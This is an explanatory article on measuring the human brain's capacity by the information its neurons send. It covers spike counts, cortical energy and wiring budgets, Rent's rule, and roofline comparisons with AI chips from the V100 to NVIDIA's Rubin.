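# Communication bandwidth as a measure of the brain's capacity

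## What it means to measure a brain by its communication

Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity usually count operations, the arithmetic steps per second that a computer would need to do what the brain's cells do. A smaller body of work measures the information those cells send one another, in signals or bits per second, and compares it with the data that computers move between their own parts. People use both measures to judge how large a computer would have to be to rival a brain.

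Two lines of work have produced such figures. In 2015 the research group AI Impacts applied a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), to the brain's network of cells. Grace (2015) announced the result in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. Some years later Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed estimating the brain's traffic in bytes per second and inferring its computing power from that. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) reported this as the "communication method" in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but warned that he had not vetted the method's numbers.

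### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites take signals in, and a single output fibre, the axon, carries them away. The optic nerve is a bundle of roughly a million axons running from the eye towards the brain. An axon can run half the length of the body, according to NINDS, the US government's institute for neurological disorders.

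When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the resulting pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its branched ends. In the usual picture, a neuron either fires a spike or does not, so its spikes are nearly identical and most of the information lies in when they occur.

Each end of the axon meets another neuron at a synapse. A spike arriving there can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a thin gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. One axon has many ends, so one spike reaches many synapses. The number of synapses it reaches is the neuron's fan-out.

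Fan-out is far larger in the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses and about 100 billion neurons, which gives each neuron 3,600 to 6,400 links, counting both incoming and outgoing. Half of these are outgoing, so the fan-out is about 1,800 to 3,200.

Even the neuron count is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the commonly quoted 86 billion to a 2009 study of four male brains, and calculated that a sample of four can only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains, using the same counting technique, gave 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. It matters little here, because the full range of 61 to 99 billion spans a factor of 1.6, while the range Grace uses for the average firing rate, 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, spans a factor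 of 20.

### Bits, bandwidth, latency and FLOP/s

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A coin toss yields one bit. Picking one of eight doors takes three bits, because each yes-or-no question can halve the options, from eight to four to two to one. Picking one of 1,000 possibilities takes about ten bits. Eight bits make a byte.

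Bandwidth is the number of bits that can pass through a channel each second, and latency is the time a bit takes to arrive. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "speed". Park, in lecture notes for a networking course at Purdue University, compares adding bandwidth to adding lanes to a highway, which lets more cars through but doesn't make any car go faster. A signal needs at least 10 milliseconds to travel the around 2,000 miles from Purdue, in Indiana, to the US West Coast, regardless of bandwidth.

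Whether bandwidth or latency matters more depends on the size of the message. Course notes from the University of Delaware compare a 1-byte message with a 25-megabyte one. At a megabit per second, the single byte takes 8 microseconds to transmit, so its arrival time depends almost entirely on whether the latency is 1 or 100 milliseconds. The large file takes 200 seconds on the same line and 2 seconds on one with a hundred times the bandwidth, and 100 milliseconds of latency adds little to either time. A count of spikes per second is a bandwidth measure. It leaves out how quickly each spike must arrive, which a computer imitating a brain in real time would also have to match.

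FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the usual measure of computing speed. One floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers held in a form like scientific notation (for example, 3.1 × 10² times 2.0 × 10⁵). The V100, a 2017 data-centre chip that Christiano and Carlsmith both use for comparison, performs about 10¹⁴ of these operations per second.

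### Why communication may be the easier thing to estimate

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano divides a computer's resources into memory (the data it can store), communication (the information it can send from one part to another) and operations. A shortage of any one wastes the others. Carlsmith observes, for example, that arithmetic units sit idle if data cannot reach them in time.

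For a brain, operations are the hardest of these to count, because nobody agrees on what an operation is. When a spike arrives at a synapse and changes the next neuron's voltage, one modeller might count a single multiplication or addition. Another might count a hundred operations, to cover learning and the chemistry of the synapse. A third might train an artificial neural network to imitate one biological neuron in detail, then count the operations needed to run 100 billion copies of it. The estimates in Carlsmith's survey of such choices range from under 10¹³ to about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and he found no consensus among neuroscientists or anyone else. Much of the disagreement is over the burden of proof. Some of the experts he spoke to start from simple models and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full biological complexity and want evidence before leaving anything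 out.

The corresponding question about communication has a more definite answer because spikes are discrete events. One can count them, at least in principle, and put a rough limit on the information in each. Christiano considers a neuron that fires about once a second, with its timing precise to a millisecond. The spike can then fall in any of 1,000 slots, and specifying the slot takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. If the timing were precise to a microsecond, there would be a million slots, and specifying one would take about 20 bits. A thousandfold error in the assumed precision would therefore only double the estimate.

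AI Impacts calls communication "much easier" to estimate than computation, for much the same reason, and adds that a communication estimate is a relatively independent check on the better-known operation counts. In 2015 the group knew of no earlier estimate of the brain's total communication.

The brain's communication is hard to count. No one can record every synapse in a living brain, and Grace says the rate at which synapses convey spikes was too hard to discover, so she used the firing rate of neurons instead. The brain also has signals other than spikes. Neurons release larger molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid, non-neuronal cells called glia send chemical signals, and the electric field around one neuron can affect its neighbours. Christiano expects all of these to carry less information than axons do, partly because the brain devotes a sizeable share of its energy and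 volume to axons, which would be odd if it had a better channel available. The slowness of the alternatives also supports this view. Carlsmith cites research in which a nerve ending needs several hundred spikes to release one packet of the larger molecules. He is less sure about gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

At very short range, communication becomes hard to distinguish from computation. Dendrites move signals within a single neuron, and Christiano notes that even a multiplication on a chip is in some sense mostly communication, since most of the work is bringing bits together. AI Impacts doesn't count anything that happens inside a neuron and accepts that its total may be too low as a result. The method is most reliable for long-distance communication, where axons are clearly the main channel.

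### Capacity, traffic and requirement

The phrase "the brain's bandwidth" can refer to three different quantities, and much confusion comes from swapping one for another. Capacity is the most a channel could carry. Traffic is what it carries in normal use. The requirement is the bandwidth a computer would need to reproduce the behaviour.

Network engineers routinely distinguish capacity from traffic. The University of Western Australia's *CITS3002 Computer Networks* course defines bandwidth as the number of bits that can pass through a connection per unit of time, and throughput as the rate measured in practice. An idealised axon shows how large the difference can be. If each second is divided into 1,000 one-millisecond slots, each holding a spike or a silence, the axon could carry up to 1,000 bits per second. A real neuron carries less because it needs a moment to recover after each spike.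 At one spike per second, the idealised axon's traffic is about 10 bits per second, a hundredth of its capacity.

Christiano and Carlsmith both speak of the brain's "bandwidth" or "communication capacity", but they calculate it from average firing rates, so their estimates measure actual traffic rather than capacity. Figures for computers are often true capacities. The V100's memory bandwidth of about 10¹² bytes per second, for example, is the most its memory can deliver, and a given program may use much less. Comparing a brain's traffic with a chip's capacity therefore makes the chip look better than it should. TEPS scores are a closer match in this respect because they measure what a machine achieved on an actual task.

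How much communication a computer needs depends on what it has to reproduce. AI Impacts interprets its figure for the brain's traffic as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate the network neuron by neuron and spike by spike. Such a simulation may well need more. In a brain the wire identifies the sender, but a computer that sends many neurons' spikes over one shared link must label each spike with its origin, and a label that identifies one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits.

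If a machine only has to perform the same tasks as a brain, the brain's communication no longer sets a minimum for the machine's. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study, explains why with an analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river may learn from studying an existing one that 100,000 bricks are enough. They will not learn the smallest number that would work, because the existing bridge is one design among many and perhaps a wasteful one. Carlsmith is writing about operations, but the point also applies to communication. A machine with a different design might do everything a brain does while moving far less data, or it might need to move more if its designers found no method as efficient as the brain's.

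### Source traffic and delivered traffic

The amount of communication measured also depends, by a factor of thousands, on how spikes are counted. Source traffic counts each spike once, however many synapses it reaches, while delivered traffic counts it once at every synapse. When a neuron with a fan-out of 2,000 fires once, it adds one message to source traffic and 2,000 to delivered traffic.

Take a network of three neurons, A, B and C. A has synapses onto B and C, B has one onto C, and C has one back onto A. Let each spike carry 10 bits.

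| Neuron | Spikes per second | Fan-out | Source traffic (bits/s) | Delivered traffic (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 60 | 90 |

B and C receive identical copies of what A sent, so the extra 30 bits in the last column contain no new information, but the copies still have to be delivered. How much load this puts on a computer depends on where B and C are placed. If they are on the same processor, A's spike can cross the link between processors once, and the receiving processor can apply it to both synapses locally. If they are on different processors, the computer may have to send the spike twice. The load on the links therefore lies somewhere between the source traffic and the delivered traffic, while the work of applying spikes to synapses grows with the delivered count.

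Someone who knew only that the network has four synapses and that its neurons fire twice a second on average would calculate 4 × 2 × 10, or 80 bits per second of delivered traffic. The right answer is 90, because the busiest neuron also has the most synapses. AI Impacts uses the same shortcut for the whole brain, multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate of neurons, and flags this as an assumption to check.

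The brain's average fan-out is 1,800 to 3,200, so its delivered traffic exceeds its source traffic by roughly that factor. The TEPS estimate measures delivered traffic because it counts a traversal at every synapse, while Christiano's totals measure source traffic because he assigns bits to each axon once. Anyone comparing the two sets of figures has to allow for fan-out before concluding that they agree or disagree.

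### The steps of the estimate

Someone who wanted to make the estimate from scratch, or to check an existing one, would proceed in this order:

1. Decide whether communication is the resource that limits the brain, or a computer doing similar work. If memory or operations run out first, matching the brain's traffic proves little.
2. Count the signals: the number of neurons (for source traffic) or synapses (for delivered traffic), multiplied by the average firing rate.
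3. Put a number of bits on each spike. The TEPS approach skips this step and treats every spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal.
4. Add up the traffic, keeping long-distance connections apart from local ones, because brains and computers both have far less bandwidth over long distances.
5. Compare the totals with what computers can move, over distances that play a similar role in the machine.
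6. Convert the result into FLOP/s, on the assumption that brains and computers strike a similar balance between moving data and operating on it.
7. Test the answer against brain simulations on supercomputers and against chips that route spikes, where engineers have had to move the signals in practice.

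## Whether communication limits the brain

AI Impacts gives three reasons for suspecting that communication is a bottleneck for the brain. First, the brain is a large computer, and as computers grow, the number of connections needed for fast communication grows faster than the number of processors. Second, computing tasks similar to the brain's tend to be limited by communication. Third, the brain devotes a lot of resources to communication, and evolution would probably have redirected them if they had been more useful elsewhere. The first two reasons rest on analogies with machines, in which moving data often takes more resources than operating on it. The third concerns the brain itself, and physiologists and anatomists have measured much of the energy and space that its signalling uses.

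### The energy budget of the cortex

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a molecule that carries energy released from glucose. Signalling uses ATP because each signal lets ions cross a neuron's membrane, and the neuron then has to pump them back. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated how much energy signalling uses in the human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He started from Attwell and Laughlin's (2001) rodent figures in *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* and scaled them up because human neurons have longer axons and dendrites and more synapses.

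By his estimate, one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Currents in the receiving neurons account for 52% of that, conducting the spike along the axon for 33%, releasing and recycling the neurotransmitter for 9%, and the spread of the spike through the neuron's own dendrites and cell body for about 6%. Yet pumping ions back after spikes uses only 13% of the neocortex's energy. Another 28% keeps neurons at their resting voltage, ready to fire, and 10% maintains the resting voltage of glia. Nearly all the rest is used for work unrelated to signalling, such as transporting materials inside cells.

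AI Impacts used this budget to argue that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication. It added the energy used for spikes to the energy used to maintain neurons' resting voltages, which gave about 40% of the brain's total. It noted that the axon accounts for roughly 30% of a spike's energy use, and suspected that the axon's share of the resting energy use was even higher.

The anatomical data that Lennie compiled from earlier studies allow a tighter estimate. He assumes that the energy a neuron uses at rest rises with the area of its membrane. His average neuron has 100 millimetres of axon, 0.3 micrometres thick, and 10 millimetres of dendrite, 0.9 micrometres thick, so the axon has about three-quarters of the membrane. Three-quarters of the resting energy is 21% of the neocortex's total energy use. Conducting spikes along axons adds almost 5%, for a total of about 26%. This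 estimate leaves out the insulated stretches of axon in the white matter beneath the cortex. It also applies only to the neocortex, which uses 44% of the brain's energy.

### Levy and Calvert's 35-fold ratio

Levy and Calvert (2021) attribute a much larger share of the cortex's energy use to communication. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, they estimate that computation uses 0.1 watts of ATP and communication uses 3.5 watts.

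Vocal's *Brain power*, a repost of a commentary on Levy and Calvert's work, explains how they define communication and computation. Communication moves information from one place to another without transforming it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation turns inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating some hidden feature of its inputs and expressing the result in the interval between its spikes. The energy used for computation is the ATP needed to pump back the ions that enter through excitatory synapses during one such interval. The energy used for communication includes that needed for the axons' resting voltage, the spikes and the recycling of the packets that hold transmitter. Growing synapses uses a separate 27% of the cortex's energy. If these three categories cover everything, the cortex runs on about 4.9 watts of ATP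 and uses 2% of it for computation.

Levy and Calvert made this division to explain how many synapses a neuron has. Each additional input improves the neuron's estimate by less than the one before but uses just as much energy. If only inputs used energy, a neuron would get the most information per joule from a small number of them. But communicating each output spike also takes a lot of energy, so it is more efficient to gather more evidence before firing. In their model, bits per joule peak at about 2,000 successful inputs per spike, close to the number they derive from data. This gives the division some support, though it also relies on the assumption that evolution maximised bits per joule.

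The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends on how the energy is counted. Levy and Calvert's earlier preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much.

It is even more sensitive to what counts as computation, and the hardest item to classify is the current that flows into a receiving neuron when a spike arrives. One could call it the last step in delivering the message or the first step in computing with it. Levy and Calvert choose computation. The commentary, however, groups spikes together with "their postsynaptic effects" and describes these expensive processes as communication. Lennie's budget shows how much the choice matters:

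| What counts as computation | Computation (share of neocortical energy) | Communication (share of neocortical energy) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currents in receiving neurons, plus the upkeep of dendrites and cell bodies | 15% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Currents in receiving neurons only | 7.4% | 27% | 3.7 |
| Upkeep of dendrites and cell bodies only, with the currents counted as communication | 7.5% | 35% | 4.7 |

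"Upkeep" here means the resting voltage and the spread of the neuron's own spikes into those parts. The second row is closest to Levy and Calvert's definition, but its ratio is about a tenth of theirs, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap. The two audits also divide the energy differently. At 9.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per ATP molecule, the value in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), Lennie's neocortex uses 5.5 watts, not far from Levy and Calvert's 4.9. Of that, 0.4 watts goes to the receiving currents and 1.5 watts to communication, compared with 0.1 and 3.5 watts in Levy and Calvert's audit. Lennie left out long-distance axons, which must account for some of the difference in communication. The totals are uncertain too, since the 2026 paper puts cortical grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and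 synapses, at only 3.09 watts.

Attwell and Laughlin's rodent budget is also closer to Lennie's ratio than to Levy and Calvert's. They estimate that in rodent grey matter, spikes use 47% of signalling energy and currents in receiving neurons use 34%. If those currents count as computation, spikes use about 1.4 times as much energy as computation. Even this ratio may be too high. *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012) revisited the earlier estimates because experiments had since shown that spikes in mammals use energy much more efficiently than those estimates assumed.

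Karbowski calculated in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) that synapses use most of the cortex's energy, often close to 90%. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a synapse has a sending side and a receiving side. According to *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, most of the energy used in transmission goes to reversing ion flows on the receiving side, which is the energy use in dispute.

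In all these estimates, communication uses a large share of the energy. For the grey matter, a ratio between 2 and 5 seems easier to defend than 35. Including the white matter would raise the ratio by an amount that can't be calculated from Lennie's figures.

### How energy limits the number of spikes

Energy limits how many messages the cortex can send. Lennie divided the energy left for spikes by the energy each spike uses and found that the cortex could sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. This is near the bottom of the range that Grace used. When Lennie changed five of his assumptions at once, each to make spikes use less energy or to make more energy available, the average rose to 0.94. By his best estimate, at 1.8 spikes per second the neocortex alone would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

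Individual neurons can fire much faster than the energy supply would allow if all cortical neurons did so at once. Lennie cites monkey neurons that reach 100 spikes per second for short periods. If a strong signal consists of ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, there is enough energy for about one cortical neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, provided that all the others stay silent. The wiring could therefore carry many more spikes than the brain has the energy to produce. However, the receiving neurons use about half the energy needed for each spike, so the limit on spikes is not purely a limit on communication.

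Hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) describes an analysis by Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain performing active tasks uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. By Lennie's estimate of the neocortex's energy budget, a 5% increase there could support roughly a third more spikes if all of it went to spikes. Axons use most of their energy to stay ready to transmit, whether or not they are sending signals. Each signal uses little energy by comparison, but the total adds up across billions of neurons.

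### The space that wiring takes up

Each cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 4,000 metres of axon and 400 metres of dendrite, according to figures compiled by Lennie. At their average thicknesses, the axons fill about 28% of the volume and the dendrites about 25%, so wiring takes up just over half of the grey matter.

Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002) offered an explanation in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*. Axons without insulation conduct faster when they are thicker, with speed proportional to the square root of diameter. Thicker axons also push everything further apart, which makes every connection longer. If φ is the fraction of the volume that wire occupies, and the volume of everything else stays fixed, then

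delay ∝ φ^(−1/4) × (1 − φ)^(−1/6).

As wires get thicker, they conduct faster, which lowers the first factor, but the tissue also swells, which raises the second. The delay is shortest when wire occupies 3/5 of the volume (φ = 3/5), and Chklovskii and his colleagues found that the fraction in real grey matter is close to this.

The share looks larger for individual neurons whose axons leave the area. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 158 mouse neurons reconstructed across the whole brain, the axons had on average 10.8 times the length and 8.1 times the volume of the dendrites. Those neurons send their output over long distances, so their proportions don't apply to the grey matter as a whole.

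Long-distance axons run mostly through the white matter, which gets its colour from their fatty insulation, myelin. *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI might borrow from biology, reports that white matter makes up about half of the human brain but uses less energy than grey matter, because insulated axons have few ion channels. Long-distance communication therefore seems to take up a larger share of the brain's volume than of its energy.

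White matter takes up a larger share of the brain as brains get bigger. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex*, found that across mammals the volume of white matter grows as the volume of grey matter to the power 1.23. A brain with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter.

Their explanation is largely geometric. They assume that each patch of cortex sends out the same total cross-section of long axons, whatever the size of the brain. The number of patches grows with the amount of grey matter, and the length of each axon grows with the width of the brain, or the cube root of its volume. Multiplying the two gives an exponent of 4/3. The cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains, so it has less surface for its volume, which lowers the exponent to about 1.23.

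The same geometry implies that larger brains are less fully connected. If every patch kept links to a fixed fraction of the others, white matter would have to grow far faster than it does. Karbowski reached a related conclusion in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size*, that brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size and biochemical demands.

### Rent's rule in brains and chips

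Chip designers describe a similar trade-off with Rent's rule. If a block of a circuit contains N elements, the number of connections that cross its boundary is roughly

E = k × N^p,

where k is a constant and p, the Rent exponent, is usually between 0 and 1. If p were 1, every element would keep the same number of outside connections however large the block became. If elements in a three-dimensional object connected only to near neighbours, the connections would have to pass through the block's surface, and p would be 2/3. An eightfold larger block would then have four times as many outside connections, so each element's share would halve. With p at 0.8, the share would fall by only a third, but the extra connections would require more and longer wires.

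One way to measure p in a physical network is to place boxes of many sizes over it, count the nodes inside each box and the links that cross its edges, and plot the two counts on logarithmic scales. The slope of the plot is p. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains and Computer Circuits* (Bassett et al., 2010) reports that human brain networks, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and computer chips all follow Rent's rule. The human value of p could also account for how white matter scales with grey matter across mammals.

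In all these networks, the pattern of connections was more complex than one that only joined neighbours in two or three dimensions. The wiring was economical but not as short as possible, which suggests that some long connections were useful enough to justify the extra wiring in both evolved and engineered networks. In the human data, however, the nodes were regions seen on brain scans, so the result does not show how the connections of single neurons scale.

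### Cannell's argument from the physics of wires

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the efficiency of the brain, approaches the energy question from physics instead of physiology. He argues that brains and chips are both mostly wiring by volume, and that wiring tends to dominate energy use when devices are packed as tightly as the wires allow. He then estimates a minimum cost for the wiring:

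1. Signalling reliably along an ordinary wire takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for each nanometre, roughly the energy of one electron at one volt.
2. The brain contains about 10⁹ metres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ nanometres.
3. Each wire carries about 10 bits per second on average.
4. Multiplying these gives about 1 watt, or perhaps 0.1 watts with lower data rates or less reliable signals.

He concludes that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit, given its layout. He estimates that the synapses' computing uses 0.1 to 1 watt, which is similar to his estimate for the wiring, so his figures don't show that wiring dominates power use.

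The length in step 2 is reasonable. Lennie's figures imply about 1.9 × 10⁹ metres of axon in the neocortex alone.

Step 1 drew the strongest objections. One critic replied that electrons in a metal behave as waves that can pass through a regular lattice, so nothing requires a fixed loss at every nanometre. The critic attributed the real losses to the wire's resistance and to charging and discharging it. Another pointed to 10-gigabit Ethernet, which uses 2 to 5 watts at each end of a 100-metre copper cable, or 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre. This is 20 to 50 times below Cannell's minimum. Cannell answered that his model predicts the capacitance of ordinary wires too closely for the match to be a coincidence. The match helps explain why his figure fits the wires on chips, but the Ethernet example is hard to reconcile with a minimum for wires in general.

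Cannell's figure is nevertheless close to the energy that real axons use. Lennie estimates that conducting one spike along 100 millimetres of axon takes about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. If the spike carries 10 bits, that is 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per bit per nanometre. Including the energy the axon uses at rest, at a firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second, makes this figure about six times higher. An axon uses this energy to pump ions across its membrane, which has little to do with the electron-sized steps in Cannell's model, so the agreement supports the size of his estimate more than his reasoning.

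Claims that the brain is near a physical limit also depend on what one counts as computation. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second and that each erases 128 bits, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts. It estimates that the brain's computing and communication together use about 3 watts, or 1.26 times that minimum. Levy and Calvert, using their own definition of a neuron's computation, find it 10⁸ times worse than the physical limit. The 2025 result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of operations, a quantity that communication estimates are meant to avoid.

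### From heavy spending to a bottleneck

Communication is the brain's bottleneck if the brain could do more with extra communication alone. Levy and Calvert estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation, but even if they are right, that ratio doesn't show whether the brain could do more.

Suppose communication and computation can partly replace each other, so that a brain's performance is C^a × M^(1 − a), where C is the amount of communication and M the amount of computation. For a fixed energy supply, performance is highest when a fraction *a* of the energy goes to communication. If evolution has optimized the split, a 35-to-1 ratio of communication to computation implies that *a* is about 0.97. Doubling communication alone would then almost double performance. But at the best split, an extra joule raises performance by the same amount whether it is spent on communication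 or computation.

In another imaginary brain, every unit of computation needs exactly one unit of communication. If a unit of communication uses 35 times as much energy as a unit of computation, energy use is again split 35 to 1. This time, doubling communication alone would achieve nothing, because there would be no extra computation to use it.

In both brains, halving the energy needed per unit of communication would almost double performance, because it would free nearly half the energy supply for other uses. Halving the energy needed per unit of computation would add only 1% or 2%. A large share of energy going to communication therefore shows that making communication more efficient would be valuable, but it doesn't show that the brain has enough of everything else. AI Impacts infers that communication must be valuable "on the margin". This is true in the first brain, but an extra joule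 of computation would be just as valuable there.

The wiring of grey matter is a real example of the same problem. By the formula for delays, wire should occupy 60% of the volume, but cutting that share to 30% would lengthen delays by only about 8%.

The argument also assumes that evolution optimised the brain for something like performance per joule. Jamadar (2025) describes the brain as organised to minimise energy use while maximising computation, and the match between measured and predicted wiring fits that description. But the brain also has to grow from an embryo, survive damage and respond quickly, and some of its wiring may serve those purposes.

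Better evidence would come from finding what the brain gives up to reduce communication. The sparse firing in Lennie's budget and the falling connectivity of larger brains are two candidates. Processing inside dendrites may be a third, since a neuron that does more work locally can send fewer messages. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes giving artificial networks active dendrites for this reason. If neurons do process more locally in order to send fewer messages, the brain is closer to the first imaginary brain than to the second, and communication is one of the resources that limit it.

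Even then, the limit might not apply to a computer. The brain's balance between communication and other resources reflects the energy needed to pump ions across membranes and the limited space for axons inside a skull, and a computer has different constraints. AI Impacts accepts that a different architecture might be limited by some other resource before communication.

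## When moving data limits AI hardware

AI Impacts claims that communication tends to limit brain-like computing tasks on machines. This is easier to check than its claim about the brain itself, because manufacturers publish how fast a chip calculates and how fast it moves data. Whether calculation or data movement limits a program depends on how much arithmetic the program does with each byte it moves.

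### The roofline model

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and has to fetch the data before it can calculate. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline* (2009), proposed a simple formula for the speed a program can reach. The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Then

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

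On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises and then goes flat, like a roof. It flattens where the intensity equals the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), the slides of a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, calls this compute-to-bandwidth ratio the "machine balance". A program with a lower intensity is memory-bound, and one with a higher intensity is compute-bound.

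Williams and his colleagues applied the formula to two generations of an AMD processor. The older system could perform 17.6 billion operations and move 15 billion bytes per second, or about 1 operation per byte. The newer one calculated slightly more than four times as fast with the same memory bandwidth, so it could perform 4.4 operations per byte. By the formula, a program with an intensity of 1 would gain nothing from the new processor.

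The formula assumes that a chip can fetch data while it calculates, so the slower activity determines the running time. Without any overlap, the two times add up and the program takes at most twice as long, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind. Real chips also fall short of their advertised peaks. The H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, reaches 80 to 85% of its peak, according to the textbook.

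### Two programs on one chip

Rubin is NVIDIA's newest generation of GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing). NVIDIA lists its speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for numbers stored in 16 bits, and its memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second. Dividing the speed by the bandwidth gives 208 operations per byte. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives a bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes per second, which would lower the ratio to 182.

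Suppose a Rubin multiplies two matrices, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The result has 100 million entries, and each takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is about 2 × 10¹² operations. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 300 million numbers, or 600 megabytes. The intensity is therefore about 3,300 operations per byte, 16 times the chip's ratio. The arithmetic takes 0.5 milliseconds and moving the data takes 0.03, so the program is compute-bound. The intensity is this high because the program uses each number in the two input matrices 10,000 times.

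Suppose the same chip runs a language model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce a token, the chip has to read every parameter and use it in one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits each, the parameters occupy 240 gigabytes, which fits in Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory.

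| | Matrix multiplication | One token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Data moved | 0.6 GB | 240 GB |
| Operations per byte | 3,300 | 1 |
| Time for arithmetic | 0.5 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Time for data movement | 0.03 ms | 12.5 ms |

The chip can write 80 tokens per second while using about 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity. Doubling its bandwidth would nearly double its speed, while doubling its FLOP/s would have almost no effect. *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing AI algorithms and chips together, likewise describes running language models on real systems as limited mainly by memory bandwidth, with arithmetic units severely underused.

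### Ratios from the V100 to Rubin

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. The table below shows whether this holds for the shorter number formats that AI programs use.

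The V100, A100 and H100 figures follow from specifications in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). The B200 figures come from CUDO Compute and the Rubin figures from NVIDIA, except Rubin's network speed, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| GPU | 16-bit speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit FLOP per byte of memory traffic | 8-bit FLOP per byte | 4-bit FLOP per byte | 16-bit FLOP per byte of network traffic |
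|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 | – | – | 20,000 |
| A100 | 313 | 1.55 | 202 | – | – | 12,500 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 295 | 597 | – | 20,000 |
| B200 | – | 8 | – | 625 | 1,250 | – |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 | 20,000 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth doubled from the V100 to the H100, then fell to roughly the A100's level on Rubin. NVIDIA put most of Rubin's extra arithmetic speed into shorter number formats. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose fourfold, memory bandwidth almost sixfold and 8-bit speed almost ninefold. The gap that Ma and Patterson describe has therefore kept growing in 8-bit arithmetic but has narrowed in 16-bit since the H100.

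Comparing ratios across formats can mislead. An 8-bit number takes up half as many bytes as a 16-bit one, so each byte of 8-bit parameters supports twice as many operations. Rubin's 8-bit ratio of 911 is therefore equivalent to a 16-bit ratio of 456, which is still more than twice its actual 16-bit ratio.

### From the chip to the network between racks

Bandwidth falls at each step away from the arithmetic units. On-chip memory is closest to them and much faster than the main memory, but very small. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures imply about 120 megabytes on each H100, so it would take some 2,000 chips to hold the 120-billion-parameter model in on-chip memory. Cerebras and Groq tried to build AI chips that used only on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson say that language models soon outgrew these chips, and both companies had to add external memory.

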